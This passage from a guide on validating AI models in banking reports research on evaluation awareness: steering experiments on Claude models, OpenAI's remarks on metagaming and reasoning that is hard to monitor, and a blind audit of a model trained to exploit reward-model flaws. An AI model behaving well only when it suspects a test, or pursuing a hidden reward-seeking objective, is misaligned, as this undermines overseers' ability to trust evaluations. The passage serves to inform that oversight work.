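5. They run the audit again, replacing each activation h at that layer with h′ = h − αv. The number α sets how strongly they weaken the representation.
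6. They compare the model's behaviour with its behaviour when left alone, and with its behaviour after a random change of the same size.

An actual activation contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (4, 1) for tests and (1, 1) for real requests, v is (3, 0). With α set to 1, an activation of (5, 2) becomes (2, 2).

The random change serves as a baseline because any disturbance can make a model behave oddly. In an invented example, a model receives 100 requests to falsify a payslip. It refuses 96 when left alone, 95 after a random change and 84 after the researchers weaken the test direction. About 11 refusals therefore depended on that direction, the difference between 95 and 84.

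Step 4 alone would prove little. Lan and colleagues warn that researchers who find a concept in a model's activations can mistake correlation for cause, and should follow up by intervening. They add that steering may work less well on inputs unlike those used to develop it, so researchers should try it on varied tests. The direction could also represent something that only accompanies tests, such as tidy formatting or invented company names.

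An early example is Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When the researchers weakened internal representations related to fake or suspicious situations, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. The model had done well partly because it recognised the tests.

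Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card's finding of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Results on other tests changed little. Anthropic offered two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with real misuse than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case the same check would occur during real misuse and the protection would hold.

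thezvi remarks that it should not be hard to find out which reading is right. One way would be to take real conversations in which people attempted misuse and check whether the test direction is active in them. If it is, the reassuring reading gains support. thezvi also reports that steering reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced unspoken awareness. If much of the awareness survived, the experiment may have underestimated its effect on behaviour.

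The technology site All Things How reports that suppressing the same kind of representation increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. This is a secondary account, so anyone relying on it should check the model's system card.

A representation's label is also a poor guide to the effects of changing the representation. *White-Box Interpretability* describes experiments on Mythos Preview with directions derived from stories about characters feeling particular emotions. Strengthening the directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and strengthening those for negative emotions made them less common. If the vendor tells the bank that it has "turned up the honesty feature" in the payslip reader, the bank should ask how the change affected the payslip readings.

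### OpenAI and Google

The safety overview at the start of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra cites no findings from the model's activations. Its evidence for better alignment is behavioural. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI writes that Astra's reasoning text has become harder to monitor and that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading it. Research on activations is an obvious candidate for developing such techniques.

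Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised what it says about metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. The company now stresses that it measures only the metagaming that appears in the chain of thought. This would not count awareness that the model leaves unwritten, which Anthropic's tools look for. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. A bank that saved the card on release day would have neither statement, so banks should record the date of their copy and check for changes.

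According to Forkast, a news site, the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from a different test with different definitions, so the two figures can't be used to rank the models.

In November 2025, Google published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate, longer report under its Frontier Safety Framework. A bank whose vendor uses a Gemini model should ask for both, since the card may leave out analyses that the report contains.

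| Model | Evidence about internals | Developer's conclusion | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Descriptions of activations from an early snapshot | No significant misalignment concern in the patterns found | METR, on AI research; no outside check of the descriptions reported with them |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Test awareness connected to a choice in 36% of audit transcripts, as given in the later Mythos 5.2 card | Low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment | METR, on AI research and not alignment; Frontier Design |
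| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same measure, 43% | Low risk, but behaviour in use is harder to predict | UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | None cited in the safety overview | Better aligned than its predecessor, but harder to monitor | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, on behaviour |

### A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

Outside evaluators often work through an API, as METR did with Opus 5.5. An experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and others, 2025) suggests what these evaluators might miss.

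Marks and others, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately trained a model to have a bad objective. Developers often use a second model, the reward model, to score answers during training. The researchers taught their model about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, but held five back. The finished model also exploited those five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, regardless of what the user wanted.

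Four teams who knew nothing about this training then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. Only the three teams with the weights and data found the hidden objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, provoked revealing behaviour from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that ideally each represent one concept. A team could use a feature linked to flaws in reward models to decide what to search for in the data.

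Supporters of interpretability often cite this result, but it is stronger evidence for giving auditors more access than for interpretability in particular. Every successful team also had the training data, which included documents describing the flaws, and searching those documents may have been enough. A real model's training data might not describe its flaws. Also, only one team lacked access, and a luckier or more skilful one might have succeeded.

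Researchers could separate the two kinds of access by giving some teams the weights and others the data. Until someone does so with more teams, the experiment supports the modest conclusion that an outsider who finds nothing through an API has not shown that there is nothing to find. The bank's validator has only API access to almost any large model.

### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its transparency chapter includes a model documentation form, where developers record details such as the model's architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data and the computing power used. Some of this information goes to companies that build on the model, so the payslip vendor can ask for it.

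A separate chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models. Before selling such a model, the developer prepares a model report for the European Commission's AI Office. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes its evaluations. The developer also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. The published examples from Mythos 5.1 lack this safeguard, because Anthropic chose them for their interest.

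Under the same chapter, developers should allocate responsibility for serious risks at every level of the company. The chapter distinguishes overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the process works. British supervisors expect a similar division in a bank, among its board, model owners, validators and auditors.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in it. They may remove trade secrets and some other sensitive material, but must describe what kind they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic uses a single compliance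 framework for this law and the EU code.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much of California's model but sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor could ask for the evidence behind an interpretability claim, but only if the developer has made one.

The EU code and the Californian and New York acts do not require a developer to provide interpretability evidence. A developer can include it in a risk assessment or rely entirely on tests of behaviour. There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice open, because a compulsory circuit diagram could be as unstable as those in the studies of circuits and would still look official. But the rules could require developers who cite internal evidence to state the model version, the number of cases and how they chose those cases. That would take little effort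 and would have settled several of the doubts about the Mythos 5.1 findings.

### What developers choose to publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though changes to the indicators may explain part of the fall. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers found companies most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

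The index is a poor guide to interpretability, because a developer can publish its data sources and energy use without studying a single activation.

Selective disclosure is harder to detect within a card than between companies. Anthropic introduces its list of internal findings as "some interesting behaviors" and does not state with the list how many transcripts the investigator read or how many showed each pattern. That is reasonable for exploratory research, but a reader can't tell whether the invented game results were one case in ten or one in ten thousand. A developer could also leave out steering experiments that ended badly. Nothing in the sources suggests that Anthropic did this, but an outsider couldn't tell if it had.

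Even so, the bank should avoid penalizing openness. Anthropic has drawn criticism over the 43% because it published the figure. A developer that never looks inside its models has no such figure to report, so its card may raise fewer concerns. If the bank compares two vendors and one has published no internal evidence, it should record that as a gap in its knowledge, not as a better result.

The bank can also ask the vendor whether the payslip reader runs on the exact version the developer studied, and whether the vendor has trained it further on payslips. This information is rarely on a card. The bank still has to run its own tests on the product it bought for anything that affects an applicant.

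## When should a committee approve, restrict or refuse a model?

By March, the validator has disproved the claim about debt in the bank's loan model, and the owner is correcting old letters. The model still predicts defaults reasonably well. The committee could replace it with a model that staff can understand, restrict its use, or stop using it. Researchers and supervisors disagree about which option a bank should prefer.

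### Is a simpler model good enough?

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because post hoc explanations can be wrong and interpretable models are often nearly as accurate.

The debt letter supports her point about explanations. With a generalised additive model, the developer could have looked up debt's effect on the score and found none. The bank would not have needed SHAP, and the letter would probably have given the right reason.

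Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Rudin on unfaithful explanations but reach a different conclusion. They would let a bank use a complex model that falls short of the usual standard of explainability, provided it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They worry that a ban would stop banks and insurers from managing risk well and improving their service.

The choice therefore depends on how much accuracy the simpler model loses, and the paper gives no figures for this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the European Banking Authority, which says complex models may perform better, and a report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which says they may not always. They also cite researchers who constrain a complex model during training to improve both its credit predictions and its interpretability. For example, a bank could train the model so that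 higher debt never raises the score.

The bank can measure the difference itself, because loan applications are tabular data, with one row per applicant and one column per input. It can train both kinds of model on the same rows. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers justify a complex model by comparing it with alternatives under substantially different inputs. Suppose the bank takes 10,000 past loans from an ordinary year and 10,000 from a year of high unemployment. Each model picks the 8,000 loans it rates safest, and the bank counts how many of those ended in default. The results are invented:

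| Loans tested | Defaults, network | Defaults, additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 240 | 248 |
| Year of high unemployment | 410 | 395 |

At an average loss of €5,000 per default, the network saves the bank €40,000 in the ordinary year and costs it €75,000 in the bad one. Those results don't justify using a model nobody can follow. If the network had avoided 80 defaults in each year, choosing the simpler model would cost the bank €400,000 a year, and the committee would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of a model people can follow.

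The comparison is fair only if the developers put similar effort into both models. If they spend a year on the network and an afternoon on the additive model, the results will favor the network. The test also leaves out everyone the bank refused in the past.

A validator still needs to check an interpretable model. A generalised additive model with forty inputs has at least forty separate effects to check, and some inputs may be proxies for a person's sex or ethnicity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues concede that even inherently interpretable models can be hard for a supervisor's staff to understand.

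### What the BIS paper proposes

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues offer their proposals as their own views, not as BIS policy. For critical activities, they suggest that supervisors could require inherently explainable models, or at least sufficiently informative explanation techniques for black boxes. They add that supervisors could require several techniques, since one may not be enough. Firms would set a standard of explainability for each use, with a higher standard where they must explain decisions to customers or regulators, or where a wrong output could have serious consequences.

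A waiver from that standard would be available only if the model fell slightly short of it, and the supervisor would also consider how risky the use was. In return, the firm would need safeguards such as these:

- frequent tests, including by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent outputs;
- continuous monitoring of outputs;
- stronger data governance and human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions;
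- for uses that could seriously harm the firm or its customers, readiness to stop using the model as soon as a relevant flaw appears.

The conditions for a waiver are hard to apply because Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't say how a firm would measure a small gap in explainability. Most of the safeguards also address bad predictions rather than false reasons. The loan model could give consistent scores, predict defaults well and never trip a circuit breaker while the bank sent thousands of letters that wrongly gave debt as the reason. Human oversight might not catch the error either.

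Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat capital models separately. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and some calculate the amount with their own models. Once it applies in full, the output floor in Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, stops the result from falling below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. In simplified terms, if the formula gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the bank must use €72.5 million.

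For complex AI models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest setting a stricter capital floor or allowing the models only for certain kinds of risk and exposure. With a floor of 85%, the bank in this example would have to use €85 million. The floor is a sensible compromise because it limits the damage from an underestimate, even one that nobody can explain. It also reduces the bank's reward for using the model. A capital floor doesn't protect loan applicants in this way. The nearest equivalent for them would be a limit on which applications the model may refuse.

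### The insurance supervisors' options

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives firms more options. An insurer could use only simple, explainable models, or it could keep a traditional model for decisions and use a complex one only to challenge or fine-tune it. The bank could take the second approach by scoring applicants with an additive model and having an officer review any case where the network's score differs sharply. The bank would then need to explain the additive model's score and the officer's decision, but not the network's score.

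A committee can also allow a complex model only with explanation tools such as SHAP or LIME. The IAIS wants insurers to consider and document the limitations of these tools. If the risks are high or the tools are too limited, it suggests that insurers consider a simpler model.

The IAIS accepts that good explanations may be impossible for systems that combine images, text, audio and video. In those cases, it recommends other measures, such as guardrails or human oversight, and expects insurers to document them. When a situation falls outside a system's intended scope, the system should fail safely or pass the case to a person. For example, if the pay period is missing, the bank's payslip reader could give no income figure and send the file to an officer.

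One of the IAIS's examples of an explanation is a customer service chatbot that tells a customer it is 85% confident in its answer about a policy and offers to connect them to a person. A confidence score doesn't explain the answer. It may still be a useful control, but only if about 85% of answers with that score are correct, which the insurer can check.

These options are more practical than a general demand for explainability because a committee can choose among them when an explanation fails. But they don't include a rule for choosing. An insurer that wants to keep its model could always pick human oversight, because it is easy to promise and hard to measure.

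### Vendor models that the bank doesn't understand

Supervisors differ more sharply over models that a bank buys and can't fully inspect. The strictest rule comes from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), whose *Model Management Standards* set minimum requirements for banks there. The rule bars banks from using a "methodology" acquired from a third party if they don't fully understand it.

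Because this rule refers to "methodology", a bank could meet it by understanding how a vendor trains a neural network, yet still not know why the network refused a particular applicant. However, the CBUAE also requires banks to check before launch that a model produces results they can explain. A bank that lacks the skills to manage a complex model should simplify or replace it. A bank that can collect enough of its own data may use a ready-made model built on outside data, but only temporarily.

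In February 2026, the central bank added a guidance note on AI, which it presented as a framework for safe and responsible use (CBUAE, 2026). The note is not legally binding, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE 2026* (2026). But banks should read it alongside the older standards, because Plenitude Consulting's *CBUAE Issues New AI and ML Guidance for Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that the central bank expects AI governance to align with them.

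Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) is more lenient, since it lets a bank validate a vendor's model on the best available information. But it expects the bank to ask the vendor for as much detail as possible, plan for the product's withdrawal and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The FSA's principles date from 2021, but Fukuoka and Yamamoto (2025), of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, write that the risk-based approach in them can apply to AI models.

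The US agencies also accept other evidence. Under their 2011 guidance, a bank with limited information about a vendor's model could rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which examines how outputs respond to changed inputs. In the 2026 replacement, the Federal Reserve and its partners recommend monitoring a vendor model and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank can use the results to justify adjusting those outputs.

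Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a US handbook that required banks to determine whether a model's explainability suited its use. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the handbook among the documents the agencies have since rescinded.

Comparing predictions with outcomes can show that a vendor's model predicts defaults well, but not that the reasons in a refusal letter are true. The Emirati rule is stricter but sets no test of full understanding. A committee could instead ask what the bank needs to understand for each use. For example, rerunning the vendor's model is enough to confirm a counterfactual, but not to explain how the network works.

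### A decision procedure

The following procedure is a synthesis of these options and the tests of explanations. No authority prescribes it. The committee first lists each use of the model separately, because it may have good reason to allow one and refuse another. For the loan model, the uses are scoring applications, showing reasons to officers, sending reasons to applicants and running further tests. For each use, the committee answers four questions:

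1. **How harmful is an error?** The committee considers who would suffer, how many people it would affect, how quickly the bank would notice and whether it could put things right. It should also consider the alternative, since refusing a model leaves decisions to an older model or to people, who make mistakes too.
2. **What is the explanation for?** A developer looking for errors can use a rough ranking of inputs. An applicant who will act on a reason needs one that is true of their own case. Mestre and colleagues make a similar distinction for a bank's fraud detection system. They recommend SHAP for routine logs, counterfactuals for disputed or reviewed transactions and a weekly set of simple rules for auditors.
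3. **Did the claim pass its tests?** The committee looks for a test of the exact claim on the current version of the model. An untested claim does not count as a pass.
4. **What other controls exist?** A control counts only if it would catch the particular error. A limit on loan size reduces the bank's losses but does nothing about a false reason in a letter.

The answers lead to one of four outcomes:

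| Outcome | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Approve | The model performs well enough, and either its claims passed their tests or nobody relies on an explanation |
| Approve with conditions | The claims passed within stated limits, and controls cover the cases outside them |
| Restrict | A claim failed or remains untested, but some uses don't depend on it |
| Refuse | An error could do serious harm and no control would catch it, or the use depends on a claim that failed |

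Before starting its review, the committee should compare the model with a simpler one. If the simpler model performs about as well, the committee can refuse the complex one for high-stakes uses and avoid most of the other questions. It should define "about as well" before seeing the results.

The committee should not let good performance make up for a failed claim. If it scored each question and added up the scores, it could approve an accurate model whose letters give false reasons.

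A hospital could use the same procedure for a model that looks for lung cancer in X-rays. Suppose the model detects cancer well, but masking the regions its heatmap highlights doesn't change its predictions. The heatmap could draw a radiologist's attention to the wrong place, and a missed cancer does serious harm. The hospital could restrict the product by switching off the heatmap and keeping the detection result, provided a trial showed that radiologists do better with that result than without it.

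The payslip reader is easier to decide on because the bank can count its errors directly. The committee can approve it without an explanation of how it works internally, provided the screen shows the payslip beside the figure and officers check every irregular payment.

Terms such as "serious harm" leave the committee too much freedom, and a committee under pressure could call almost any harm minor. Written reasons help because a validator can compare them across models and ask why the bank treated two similar risks differently. The CBUAE similarly expects a model committee to justify its choice thoroughly, whether it decides to leave a model unchanged, adjust it, rebuild it or withdraw it.

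### The decision on the loan model

The owner returns with a corrected SHAP explanation and a template for letters that names the main reason for each refusal. The new settings no longer credit debt with an effect that comes from income. But the bank hasn't settled whether to compare refused applicants with all applicants or only with approved ones, and the choice can change the main reason. The details below are invented:

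| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision date and model | 5 March; consumer loan network, version 4.2 |
| Harm from an error | An applicant could lose a loan, or spend months acting on a false reason |
| Purpose of the explanation | To tell refused applicants the main reason |
| Test result | The main reason changed in 58 of 200 closed applications when the reference group changed |
| Other controls | Officers can review refusals, but can't tell from the screen which reason is right |
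| Customer notice | Not approved |
| Further testing | Approved, on closed applications only; no results go to applicants |
| Lending | Restricted: an officer reconsiders every refusal; letters may name only a change that would have led to approval, confirmed by rerunning the model |
| Needed for approval of the notice | A reference group chosen before the next run, with written reasons; then a test of each named reason on 200 new cases |
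| Responsible and deadline | Head of consumer lending, 30 April; the permission to lend on these terms ends that day unless the committee renews it |

The committee blocks the notice because the main reason given to 58 of the 200 applicants would change with the choice of reference group, and nobody has justified that choice. It has no reason to block further tests, which can't mislead an applicant and may settle the question. A bank can't keep refusing applicants without giving them the reasons they are legally entitled to, so in the meantime the committee allows a narrower letter that doesn't depend on a reference group.

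Choosing the group only settles what "main reason" means. Before the committee can approve the notice, the validator must also change each named input and check that the score responds.

### What reopens the decision

The bank should name the events that reopen a decision when it makes the decision, because later the owner may prefer to treat a change as minor. This list is a recommendation:

| Event | What the bank does first |
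|---|---|
| New model version | Reruns the tests on saved cases before using any old claim |
| Changed data | Checks whether the test cases still resemble current applicants and whether each input still means the same thing |
| Drifting explanations | Finds out whether the model, the applicants or the explanation settings changed |
| Successful complaint | Searches for other people who received the same reason |
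| Incident | Suspends the affected use and saves the logs |
| Vendor update | Asks what changed and tests the new version before switching to it |

Supervisors set different thresholds for a new version. The CBUAE's standards require a new identification number for a recalibrated model, meaning one with new parameter values in the same structure. The FSA asks a bank's control staff to consider revalidation after a material change, which leaves more room for judgement. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that nobody has made clear what counts as a change in an AI model, and some models update automatically as new data arrive. The CBUAE's approach is safer for explanations, because retraining can change the reasons for a refusal even if accuracy stays the same, and rerunning saved tests takes little effort.

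Complaints need sorting by cause. The IAIS expects customers to be able to correct their data and ask for a person to intervene. If a complaint succeeds because the bank recorded the wrong income, the model may be fine. But correcting the data can also show that the reason given for a decision was false, as it did with debt.

For vendor models, the IAIS suggests contracts that define how updates and retraining will work. The bank should ask for notice of each update and time to run the old and new versions side by side.

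### Measuring drift in explanations

Supervisors already expect firms to watch for changes in a model's data and performance. The IAIS mentions automatic alerts for significant changes in the data. For certain high-risk uses, it also wants insurers to regularly extract and document the relationships a model has inferred. A bank that does this with the same method each time can compare the results to see whether its explanations are drifting.

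One simple measure uses each input's share of all attributions. The bank takes a set of applications, ignores the plus and minus signs, and averages the size of each input's attribution. It then divides each average by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. The drift between two dates is

D = ½ Σ |s(j, new) − s(j, old)|

where s(j) is the share of input j and the sum runs over all inputs. D is 0 if no share has changed and 1 if the attributions have moved to entirely different inputs. Suppose income's share falls from 0.50 to 0.35, the share for time in the current job rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and everything else stays at 0.20. Then D is half of 0.15 plus 0.15, or 0.15.

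SHAP results vary slightly between runs, so the bank needs to know how large D can be by chance. It can repeat the original calculation 20 times with different random seeds. If D never exceeds 0.02 between any two of those runs, a value of 0.15 is very unlikely to be noise.

To find the cause of drift, the bank should change one thing at a time. It can run the old and new models on the same saved applications, where any drift beyond noise comes from the model. To measure drift that comes from the applicants, it can run the same model on last year's and this year's applications. It must keep the reference group and other settings fixed in both comparisons, because updating the reference group every month could produce drift even when neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

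Averages can also hide changes that matter to individuals. Suppose the main reason changes from income to time in the job for half the applicants, and from time in the job to income for the other half. D could be zero even though every letter would have to change. The bank should also measure the share of saved applications that get a new main reason, and set a limit on it in advance.

The bank still needs the monthly check on a random sample of its letters, because an explanation can be wrong from the start and never drift, or drift without being wrong.
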